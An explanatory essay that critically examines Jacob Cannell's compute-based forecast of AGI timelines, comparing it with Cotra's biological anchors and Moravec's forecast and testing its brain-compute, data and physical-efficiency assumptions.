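# Jacob Cannell's cumulative optimization power model of AI timelines

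## What the model claims and how it differs from biological anchors

Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities often start from hardware. A forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain does and when computers will do as much at an affordable price, then treats that date as a guide to when machines might think as well as people. Researchers have made such estimates since at least the 1980s, but they disagree about what to count and how much the count matters.

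Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and deep learning, has argued since 2015 that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine which AI would match once its hardware caught up. In October 2022 he posted a forecast on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. His central claim is that the intelligence of a brain or an artificial neural network depends mainly on the total computation it uses for learning, which he calls "cumulative optimization power". The computation used for AI has grown fairly regularly, and Cannell extrapolated that growth to give a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as a human in all areas, by 2032.

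An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through many simple units. The connections between units have adjustable weights, called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the output. Each adjustment takes a lot of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The total over all of training is the training compute. They measure speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A brain also has a computing speed, and its total computation grows as it learns.

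GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A factor of two hardly matters at this scale, so people compare such numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

### The formula and its conditions

Cannell's formula is short:

perf ~ P = C × T

"Perf" is the relative intelligence or capability of a system, C is the number of operations it performs in one cycle, and T is the number of cycles it spends learning. The product of C and T is P, the cumulative optimization power. For a brain, C is roughly the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 10⁴ of them. Cannell assumes 100 cycles a second over the 10⁵ seconds that the worm takes to mature, so T is 10⁷ and P is about 10¹¹.

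Cannell thinks that if experts ranked a long list of brains and networks by intelligence, P would explain more of the ranking than any other equally simple quantity he knows of. This is weaker than the literal reading of the formula, in which a system with ten times the compute is ten times as intelligent. Nobody has a scale of intelligence on which that means anything. In the comments under the post, he claimed even less, saying that the model implies only a correlation.

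The claim applies only to the best systems of their kind, with architectures flexible enough to learn many things and learning algorithms that don't waste computation. It also assumes that model capacity N (the bits a brain or network can store in its synapses or parameters) is roughly proportional to data size D (the bits of input it learns from). Cannell reasons that a general learner may, in the worst case, have to store everything it has seen, so its capacity should not fall far below D.

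These conditions make the claim more plausible but harder to refute. When a network with a large P performs badly, a defender can always blame the architecture or the training data. Cannell said in advance that he expected many networks with more training compute than a human brain to fall short of AGI for such reasons.

In Cannell's account, P is a constraint, so a system needs enough of it to have a capability, but having enough doesn't guarantee the capability. He argues that the constraint still predicts the performance of real brains and AI fairly well, because selection should leave surviving systems close to the limit their compute allows. Neural tissue burns energy, so evolution selects against animals with more brain than they use. Chips and electricity cost money, so competition similarly selects against companies that use more compute than a task needs. This argument works better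 for mature products than for research prototypes, and several of the networks on Cannell's list were research prototypes.

The Ethereum row of his table shows what P achieves on its own. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency, and until September 2022 it ran on "proof of work", in which miners used graphics cards to compete at solving arbitrary numerical puzzles. Cannell puts the effort at 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about as many as three million high-end cards could have performed in five years on other work. That is 5,000 times his figure for a human brain. Under capabilities he wrote "Entropy", and he entered zero for both N and D because the cards had nowhere to store learned information and no data to learn from.

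### Cotra's biological anchors

When Cannell wrote, the best-known forecast of this type was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She used four biological quantities to derive six estimates of the compute required, called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The requirements in the table assume 2020 algorithms.

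| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain while growing up | 10²⁸ after adjustments | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Speed of the brain | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Speed of the brain | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Speed of the brain | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | Size of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
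| Evolution | Computation by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. For these, Cotra took the brain's speed to be about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and added a factor of ten, on the view that human designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. Networks of the time had a fairly steady ratio of operations to parameters, and from this she inferred that a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The next step was to ask how much data a network of that size needs. Cotra used a scaling law, an empirical formula fitted to existing networks, and with her central values the whole calculation is

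training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8

F is the model's speed. The last two factors together give the number of data points. H is the horizon length, or how much experience the model needs before it gets one useful learning signal. *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander's summary of the report, contrasts a slot machine, which pays out or doesn't within a second, with a new company, whose founder may wait ten years to learn whether it has succeeded.

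With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ data points. If each takes one second, training requires about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and this total grows in proportion to the horizon length. Cotra's three ranges of horizon length centre on half a minute, nine hours and a year. Her medians run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and they come from probability distributions, so they don't exactly match a calculation with single values. Cannell instead quoted the rounded figures in Alexander's summary, 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶, and so understated the gap between the two models.

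Cotra thought the horizon might be as long as a year because a transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution tuned that ability over generations that lasted months or years, and a training process might need episodes of similar length to tell a good learner from a slightly worse one. She listed ways around this problem, such as human feedback on short stretches of work, and called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

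Cotra combined the anchors with falling chip prices, better algorithms and growing budgets to estimate a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In August 2022, two months before Cannell's post, she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought an AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that such an AI might not need long-horizon training. In early 2026 she wrote, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), that her January forecasts for AI software engineering already looked much too conservative.

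### One lifetime of experience or 600,000

Cannell estimates that training a human brain takes 10²⁵ operations, or about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the 10⁹ seconds (roughly 30 years) that a person takes to grow up and train. Cotra's hypothetical network runs at the same speed, so the whole difference between his 10²⁵ and the 6 × 10³⁰ above comes from the amount of experience. At the shortest horizon, the network gets 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds of it, about 600,000 times as much as the human. Cannell assumes that AI can learn about as much from each operation as a brain does, while Cotra assumed that it would keep needing data the way the networks of 2020 did.

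She did consider the lifetime total, which she put at 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 10⁹ seconds), within a factor of ten of Cannell's number. But she raised the median about a thousandfold and gave the anchor little weight. She pointed out that GPT-3 had read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft, had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes, yet neither was anywhere near transformative. Babies may also be born with expectations about faces, language and physical objects that a network has to learn. Finally, if the lifetime anchor were right, there was a good chance that a company could already have trained transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had done so even though several had the money.

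Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, answered by assuming, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from deep learning and that nobody has worked out yet. On those assumptions, how much data GPT-3 needed doesn't indicate how much a brain-like system would need. The missing investment needs no special explanation either, since companies can't run an algorithm that hasn't been developed.

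Byrnes also accused Cotra of double-counting. She had supported her thousandfold increase partly by comparing human artifacts with their natural counterparts, which usually perform much better. But the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already translates neurons into computer operations, so it includes the inefficiency of imitating a brain on chips. He roughly estimated that a computer at that speed draws 200 kilowatts, compared with 20 watts for a brain. Another factor of a thousand for the general inferiority of human designs would raise that to 200 megawatts, which he thought made no sense. He guessed that the correction factor should be far below one, since a programmer can, for example, replace a rhythm-generating circuit of 30 neurons with one line of code for a sine wave.

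The double-counting argument helps Cannell, but the idea of a missing algorithm fits his view less well, because he thinks that deep networks and brains already learn in much the same way. He did concede a "software gap" between them, and expected it to close fairly soon after the hardware caught up. But Cotra's economic objection is stronger the smaller that gap is. At the price she used for 2020, Cannell's 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $100 million. His post suggests the reply that researchers find good algorithms by trying many of them, so one affordable run at the scale of the brain is not enough, and progress has to wait until such runs are routine.

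### The dispute in the comments

Cannell wrote that none of Cotra's anchors explained the past progress of deep learning. He argued that, by her formula, AI in 2022 should have been nowhere near primate-level vision, let alone human-level. A commenter who responded to the comparison point by point under the post thought that both models fitted the past about equally well, but granted that vision was a good example and asked to see the calculation. Cannell responded by adding evidence to the post that vision networks resemble the visual cortex, but this was not the calculation the commenter had asked for.

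By Cannell's estimates, an owl monkey's visual cortex has about a thousandth of the capacity of a human brain. If Cotra's network is shrunk by that factor and the horizon stays at one second, her formula gives a training requirement of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's image model CLIP, which Cannell ranks above the monkey's visual cortex, took about 10²¹. On these numbers Cannell is right, because the formula's figure is more than 10,000 times what CLIP took. This is a rough comparison, however, and I would not rely on it too heavily.

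Cotra built her formula for a transformative system, not a specialised module, and an image classifier may get learning signals more than once a second. CLIP's ranking also rests mostly on classifying pictures, which Cannell estimates involves about a tenth of the neurons in biological vision.

Cotra's own check gave a different result because she compared networks and animals by computation per second rather than by the total computation used for learning. By her measure, the networks of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw nothing obviously wrong with that. The commenter weakly agreed that Cannell's comparison of training with lifetime learning was better.

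They made less progress on horizon length. Cannell objected that Cotra's report had invented the term, and that if the effect were real, it would already have appeared in machine learning papers. The commenter replied that its absence from papers is not an argument against it. Cannell then gave a better argument, based on what the term might mean. If a long horizon means that rewards are rare, he said, brains and advanced networks get around this by learning to predict their own input, which gives them constant feedback. If it means learning how to learn, that is an optional technique, and developers will use it only where it speeds things up.

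The complaint about papers was soon out of date, because in early 2023 Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman published experiments that varied the horizon length of a toy task built from handwritten digits. Longer horizons mostly changed the scaling law's multiplying constant rather than its exponent, broadly as Cotra had assumed. A toy task can't show how large the multiplier would be for an AI that does scientific research, and Cotra had already moved towards short horizons on that question.

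The commenter's remark about inputs has held up best. With the commenter's preferred values, Cotra's model predicted transformative AI in the 2020s. Cotra had warned when she released her report, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that many inputs were still unsettled. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traced most of the error to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would increase what each FLOP could achieve by about 30% a year, but later data suggested 200%. With corrected inputs, an updated version of her model predicts AGI in 2030. Alexander also thought that all three horizon ranges were off by at least a factor of ten, but that this barely affected the date.

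*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) is much more critical, arguing that estimating the compute AGI requires is the hard part of such a forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Both verdicts have some merit. A model that gives 2030 or 2052 depending on its inputs deserves little credit for either date. Cannell's model has the advantage of fewer inputs to adjust, but it depends very heavily on one of them, the total for a human brain.

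### Moravec's earlier forecast

Cannell called his model an upgrade of Hans Moravec's, and the commenter replied that Cotra's was too, with more conservative inputs. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out his forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He compared the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and arrived at about 10¹³ operations per second. He then extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing.

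Cannell gives the date of Moravec's resulting prediction as around 2028, while other accounts give it as 2010. In the book, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach the speed of a human brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Cannell's date is close to the one for personal computers.

Both of Moravec's dates concern computer speed. A computer as fast as a brain could run a program as capable as a brain, but someone has to produce the program first, and his price trend left out the resources that would take. Cannell and Cotra both try to account for those resources by forecasting training compute.

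## The compute estimates and whether they track capability

Cannell supports his formula with a table of brains, brain regions and artificial networks sorted by P. He chose most of the entries for their importance, before doing any calculations. The selection below gives N and D in bits.

| System | P (operations) | N (bits) | D (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | 10⁵ | 10⁸ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
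| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| VPT | 5 × 10²² | 3 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹² |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Human linguistic cortex | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |

AlexNet is the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular. VPT is an OpenAI agent that learned to play Minecraft, mostly from videos of people playing it, and Chinchilla is a 2022 language model from DeepMind. The linguistic cortex is the part of the brain that handles language, and Cannell estimates that it makes up about a tenth of the brain.

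Cannell calculates a brain's P from its synapse count, the rate at which synapses operate, and the time the animal takes to mature. For example, a honey bee has about 10⁹ synapses, and he assumes that each performs 100 operations a second over the 10⁶ seconds (about ten days) the bee takes to mature, which gives 10¹⁷. For N, he allows about five bits per synapse and rounds up. For D, he uses the 10⁴ facets of the bee's eyes, each sending about 100 bits a second over the same ten days.

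The human calculation starts from about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Neurons fire about once a second on average, so the brain performs roughly 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. These operations are sparse, meaning most synapses are idle at any moment. The chips that train neural networks mostly do dense arithmetic, multiplying every number whether or not it matters. Cannell counts one sparse operation as equal to about 100 dense ones, which gives 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and, over 10⁹ seconds, 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about the same as counting 100 operations a second for every synapse, so he treats humans and bees alike.

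P counts only what an animal learns in its lifetime. A worm that matures in about a day gets most of its behaviour from its genes, and Cannell concedes that evolution outweighs learning in the smallest brains. He argues that a genome can hold only enough information for a tiny brain, so larger brains have to learn. That is reasonable for ravens and people, but the animals at the bottom of the table depend little on the learning that P measures.

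### Firing rates and the hundredfold conversion

Without the hundredfold conversion, the human total falls to 10²³, a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. AI would then have passed the human level of P in 2020 with GPT-3, even though that model struggled with arithmetic.

The same change has to apply to every brain, so the brain estimates all fall by the same factor and stay in the same order, but they fall relative to the networks. AlexNet goes from 5 times the bee's compute to 500 times, and overtakes the lizard. VPT goes from 2.5 times the raven's compute to 250 times. The forecast depends on comparing brains with machines, and the result of that comparison depends largely on the conversion.

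Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, shows how uncertain the brain's computing speed is. Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would cover the brain's signalling and learning, assuming that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second and that each spike reaching a synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Cannell's factor of 100 matches the top of that last range, but Cannell uses it to account for sparsity, while Carlsmith included it to allow for possible complications in how neurons respond.

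Carlsmith's range gives a human P between 10²² and 10²⁶ over 10⁹ seconds. The low end is below VPT's figure, and the high end is ten times Cannell's figure for a human. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, which gives a P of 10²⁴. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He warned against treating the answer as the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s, which he compared to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. Cannell needs such an equivalence because he puts brains and networks on one scale. He also argues that physics rules out a much higher figure for the brain, but that argument doesn't rule out a lower one.

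### P against simpler measures

Cannell's post has no regression, correlation coefficient or other measure of fit. P is supposed to explain the rankings of an imaginary committee of experts, and Cannell supplies those rankings himself.

Cannell calls the order of the six whole brains (worm, bee, lizard, cat, raven, human) obvious, and few people would object. P reproduces this order, but so does brain capacity (N) alone, and so does the learning time he allows each animal, which rises from 10⁵ seconds for the worm to 10⁹ for the human. Because both factors give the same order, their product must too. These six brains therefore can't show that P predicts intelligence better than brain size does.

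An animal with a large brain and a short childhood would be a better test. Cannell mentions the long-finned pilot whale, which has about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ neurons in its cortex, compared with 1.5 × 10¹⁰ in a human, and matures about 50% faster. If synapses increase in proportion to neurons, the whale's P is slightly higher than a human's. Cannell suggests that the open ocean offers less to learn from, and that a huge animal can support a large brain without using it efficiently. Both explanations are plausible, but he needs them because P alone wrongly predicts that the whale is slightly more capable than a human.

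Artificial neural networks allow a cleaner comparison because developers can change size and training separately. Chinchilla outperformed GPT-3 with less than half the parameters and twice the training compute, as Cannell would expect. He has argued elsewhere that a small network trained for longer can match a large one trained briefly.

More recent evidence points the other way. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes two language models with almost the same number of parameters (35 and 37 billion), trained on the same 22 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The first is dense and uses all its parameters for every token. The second is a sparse mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts and uses about a seventh as many parameters at a time. Training took about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point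 operations (FLOP) for the dense model and about 6 × 10²³ for the sparse one, by the standard rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token. The sparse model still matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark.

Here N and D predict the result better than P does, though the sparse model also had two architectural improvements, and a factor of seven is within the order of magnitude of error that Cannell allows for brains. The result also gives some support to his conversion, because it suggests that a sparse operation can be worth several dense ones. But the factor it suggests is about seven rather than a hundred, and the model's sparsity is quite different from the brain's.

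Cannell's comparisons of game-playing agents with animals are rougher still. He suspects most people would rank DQN, DeepMind's 2013 Atari player, around the honey bee or perhaps the lizard, and VPT around the cat. DQN took 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, 1/25 as many as the bee, while VPT took 25 times as many as the cat. These errors are small in a table that covers 14 orders of magnitude, but larger relative to the gap between a cat and a human, which is less than four orders of magnitude.

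### Capacity and data

Cannell also claims that successful brains and networks have about as many bits of capacity as bits of data. In the comments, he called the fit "shockingly good" and said it undermined the common view that deep learning wastes data. He was replying to a commenter who found the idea novel but wanted to see a graph and check the calculations.

N and D agree within about one order of magnitude for the human brain, GPT-3 and Chinchilla. However, the bee takes in 100 times more bits than it can store, and the roundworm 1,000 times more. If a general learner needs enough room to store its input, as Cannell argues, the bee and the roundworm have far too little.

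Some of the agreement elsewhere depends on adjusting for compression. An image network such as AlexNet applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, whereas a brain needs separate synapses for each position. Cannell therefore uses the number of operations the network performs per step to estimate how large it would be if every connection had its own weight. This raises AlexNet's capacity from 2 × 10⁹ bits to 10¹⁰. He adjusts data downward because the retina compresses what the eye sees before sending it to the brain. He divides the size of raw image data by about 100 and video data by about 1,000, which reduces AlexNet's training data from 2 × 10¹² bits to 2 × 10¹⁰.

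The reasoning behind the two adjustments is sensible, but their effect can be enormous. VPT stores about 10¹⁰ bits and trained on 2 × 10¹⁵ bits of raw video, 200,000 times as much. After both adjustments, the two numbers are nearly equal. For the linguistic cortex, Cannell's lower figure for D counts only words, and his upper figure counts everything a piece of cortex of that size receives. The range covers more than four orders of magnitude, so almost any capacity would fit.

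The human D comes entirely from vision, at about 10⁷ bits a second through the optic nerves for 30 years. By this count a person receives 2,000 times as much data as GPT-3 did, although GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any human reads. Gwern Branwen objects to this kind of accounting in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). He argues that most sensory input is so repetitive that its raw bitrate is meaningless, and that attempts to measure the content of an image usually reduce it to a few hundred or thousand tokens. He adds that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be surprising if sensory bandwidth mattered so much. Cannell's figure already allows for compression in the retina, but not for repetition over longer periods, as when someone looks at the same scene for hours. If Branwen is right, the human D should be much smaller, and its match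 with N is partly luck.

Newer language models fit less well than GPT-3 did. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, trained on 33 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's size N is about 2.6 × 10¹³ bits. At Cannell's ten bits per token, its training data D is 3.3 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 13 times N. DeepSeek stores most of the parameters in only four bits, which raises the ratio to about 50. The dense K2-Horizon model has an N of about 6 × 10¹¹ and a D of 2.2 × 10¹⁴, a ratio of roughly 400.

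Cannell could answer that his rule covers only efficient training, and that companies deliberately train small models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run. But he said that the match between N and D undercut much of the lesson of Chinchilla, which was to train smaller models on more data, and developers have since gone much further in applying that lesson. DeepSeek's model is also a useful reference point for P because its pre-training used about 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Cannell's figure for the human brain.

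### Networks and brain regions compared directly

Cannell added evidence to his post from studies that compare neural networks with the matching part of the brain. Measuring both on the same scale makes more sense if they compute the same things in the same way.

One study he cites, by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021, compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. For each model, the researchers fitted a linear formula to predict the brain's activity from the model's internal activity, then tested it on material not used in the fitting. Much of the variation in brain recordings is noise that no model can predict, but the best models predicted nearly all of the remaining, explainable variation in responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better.

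Several papers from 2026 question how much these scores mean. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports that 83–92% of a brain-alignment score survived when the researchers destroyed the correspondence the score was supposed to measure. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) proposes reserving the word "alignment" for matches that pass stricter tests, including whether a model reproduces the way one person's brain resembles another's.

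*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), a brain-imaging study in three languages, again found that language models predict activity across a wide network of brain areas. But neither how surprising the words were nor how far the model had compressed its information explained which layers matched the brain best. Cannell took the earlier studies to show that the cortex and language models both learn by prediction and go through matching stages. The new results fit better with the idea that both simply represent words and meanings in similar ways.

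There is also evidence for Cannell's view. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to be less like the brain while trying to preserve their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept their resemblance to the brain, so at least part of that resemblance seems useful.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 vision networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. They compared each network with recordings from four areas of primate visual cortex and checked whether it confused the same objects as primates do. With more compute, the networks' mistakes became steadily more primate-like, and the fitted curve approaches a perfect score, but the match with neurons levelled off at about 0.48 out of 1.

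These results partly support Cannell. His formula is about capability, and more compute did make the networks behave more like primates. But their internal similarity to primate brains stopped increasing, so he can't assume that one operation in a network does the same work as one in a cortex. Behaviour also improves slowly with compute. On the fitted curve, a network with CLIP's 10²¹ FLOP scores about 0.54, and a score of 0.9 would take around 10³² FLOP, though that extrapolates far beyond the data.

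### Cats, Minecraft and other disputed cases

Cannell first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as trained or expert humans. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this seemed "wildly false". Shah helped organise a Minecraft competition whose entrants could start from VPT and adapt it to new tasks. He pointed out that an agent with human-level skill would already have the abilities those tasks required. After reading more about the competition, Cannell narrowed his claim to crafting diamond tools. He gave only about a 20% chance that anyone would win the competition's Blue Sky award that year, an estimate Shah thought reasonable.

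Shah also rated VPT well below a cat. He said that simulated worlds are usually far less varied than the real one, and that VPT might have memorised common human strategies instead of learning to plan. Cannell answered that many housecats see little beyond one house, and that cats aren't great at inventing strategies either. He guessed that VPT's methods could learn to do well in a realistic cat simulator, given training video from cameras on cats' heads. Shah didn't expect this to work with VPT's compute budget if the simulator were as varied as the real world.

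Another commenter thought that cats have the same sort of general intelligence as people, but much less of it. The commenter said that a patient trainer can teach a cat to respond to commands, and that it wasn't clear what it would mean for VPT to do that. Cannell doubted that a cat wired into Minecraft could learn the many steps needed to make diamond tools. He agreed that the cat's brain is more general than VPT, but not that the cat is more capable in the sense that matters for AGI. This is a concession because he says elsewhere in the post that more lifetime compute brings greater generality, and VPT has 25 times the cat's P.

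One reader suggested testing the claim by training a network to match a cat's visual cortex while allowing for the flexibility of real animals. Cannell replied that networks already match human visual cortex at recognising images. He also said a direct model of even a honey bee's brain might come after AGI, because nobody has an economic reason to build one. If so, the most direct test of his animal comparisons may come too late to inform the forecast.

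Another commenter offered two possible counterexamples. The first was PaLM, which took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a quarter of Cannell's figure for a human. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* describes a 540-billion-parameter model with state-of-the-art results on most of the language tasks it was tested on, but the commenter thought it was far below human level. Cannell replied that the imagined committee would rank PaLM above GPT-3 and perhaps level with human linguistic cortex, and he predicted that it would beat typical humans on some language tasks. His answer is fair because PaLM's compute is close to his figure for the linguistic cortex, and he had never claimed that a language model matched a whole brain.

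Gato, a single DeepMind network that plays Atari games, captions images and controls a robot arm, is a harder case for the model. The commenter considered it less capable than a typical lizard. Cannell, without looking up its training compute, placed it closer to a raven. DeepMind trained Gato on 256 chips for about four days, which comes to at most 10²² FLOP, so Cannell's guess agrees with his formula. But two people who had thought about the question placed the same network at opposite ends of a range that covers a factor of about 2,000 in P, and a real committee might not agree much more closely.

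Cannell's general defence was that the model predicts only a correlation in a huge and very noisy dataset. He argued that because the model is so simple, even a weak correlation would be strong evidence for it, and said it would take "enormous piles of evidence" to convince him that another model was better.

This means PaLM, Gato and the cat don't refute the model, but it also makes the model much harder to test, because no single system can count against it and nobody has assembled the huge dataset or the committee's scores. Simplicity is no reason to prefer P to N or learning time either, since P is the product of the two. A proper test would fix the list of systems in advance, get rankings from people who hadn't seen the compute figures, and check whether P predicted those rankings better than N or learning time did.

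The defence also weakens the forecast, because a loose correlation could hold across 14 orders of magnitude and still be of little use for predicting capability within the last two or three, which are the ones that matter for AGI. The disagreement over Gato covers a factor of about 2,000, which is larger than the factor of 500 between a raven and a human in Cannell's table.

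## The claim that the brain is near physical limits of efficiency

Besides counting synapses, Cannell argues from physics that the human brain can't do much more than 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A brain runs on about 10 watts. If every operation uses some minimum amount of energy, that power limits how many operations the brain can do per second, and Cannell calculates that it is already close to that limit.

A ceiling near 10¹⁶ rules out one explanation some people give for the absence of AGI, which is that the brain does far more computation than any current chip. It also changes what a slowdown in chip progress would mean for the forecast. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and any forecast that extrapolates computing growth is at risk if the doubling stops. Cannell accepts that Moore's law is ending, but he argues that this is because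 chips are approaching the same physical limits that constrain the brain. He therefore takes its end as a sign that machines have nearly caught up with the brain.

### From one bit to a whole brain

Cannell set out the physics in an earlier post, *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer can release as heat when it erases one bit. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), or 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit alone is a very loose constraint, since 10 watts would be enough for about 3 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Cannell needs several more steps to get down to 10¹⁶.

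Cannell's argument starts with the errors that heat causes by constantly jostling the parts of a computer. He says that a switch working at the bare limit would either be uselessly slow or give the wrong result half the time. A more reliable switch needs a higher energy barrier. By his figures, a switch with 0.1 eV per bit fails about 1% of the time, and one with 1 eV almost never fails.

Sending signals also takes energy, and wires take up most of the volume of both chips and brains. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses the bit energy again to copy the bit from its neighbour. Moving one bit a millimetre therefore takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which he finds is close to what real chips use. The brain has roughly a billion metres of nerve fibre carrying about 10 bits a second, so its signalling should take between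 0.1 and 1 watt.

The last step concerns the synapse, which Cannell treats as a small analog multiplier. It scales each incoming signal by its strength, much as a neural network multiplies an input by a parameter. An analog device represents a number by how many charged particles flow through it, and that count fluctuates at random. Each extra bit of precision requires about four times as many particles, so eight bits require on the order of 100,000. Each particle takes a little under 0.1 eV, so one multiplication uses about 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain's synapses should therefore use another 0.1 to 1 watt, and a 10-watt computer made of such devices could do at most 10¹⁶ multiplications a second.

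Wiring and synapses together account for up to 2 of the brain's 10 watts. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires, and he thinks one with a tenth of the radius might be possible. But it would be very hard to cool, because without active cooling the same 10 watts would heat it to about 1,180 kelvin.

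This ceiling doesn't directly support Cannell's figure for the brain. It applies to physical operations in synapses, and the brain performs only about 10¹⁴ of those a second. Cannell multiplies that by a hundred to convert it to his scale, but thermodynamics doesn't determine the conversion rate. By the same conversion, a brain working at the ceiling would score 10¹⁸.

### Graphics processors and the end of Moore's law

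Cannell compares the brain with the graphics processors (GPUs) that train most neural networks. By his estimate, a GPU from 2021 does about as many operations a second as a brain but draws about 300 watts, 30 times as much as the brain. The GPU uses a few hundred electrons to switch a transistor, though in theory one would be enough. That puts it about two orders of magnitude from the limit, or closer to one order of magnitude once he accounts for the wires.

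The GPU falls much further behind on memory. It has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store a network the size of the brain, so a developer would need about 1,000 GPUs, which could together run 1,000 copies of the network at once. The GPU also stores connection strengths in separate memory chips and must fetch them at every step. Moving 10¹⁵ bits over three centimetres takes about 3,000 joules, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. A brain stores each strength in the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, which Cannell estimates is about 10,000 times less data.

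In his forecast, Cannell put the practical limit for reliable switching at about 10⁻¹⁸ joules and said that chips were approaching it quickly. Another reason he didn't worry about Moore's law was that training compute would keep rising for a few years as companies bought Nvidia's forthcoming H100, even if chips never improved after that. The H100 could do 3.6 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, compared with 6 × 10¹⁴ for the previous generation of GPU.

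One commenter, unimpressed by the argument from the end of Moore's law, suspected that people who expect AGI later mostly think the brain has better algorithms, not more efficient hardware. Cannell replied that a sizable group does believe the brain has far more compute than current GPUs. His argument works only against that group.

It also conflates efficiency with total computation. Being near the same limit as the brain means doing a similar number of operations per joule. A 10-megawatt data centre draws a million times as much power as a brain, so it can do far more total computation even if it is much less efficient. Machines could therefore exceed the brain's lifetime compute well before chips reached any physical limit.

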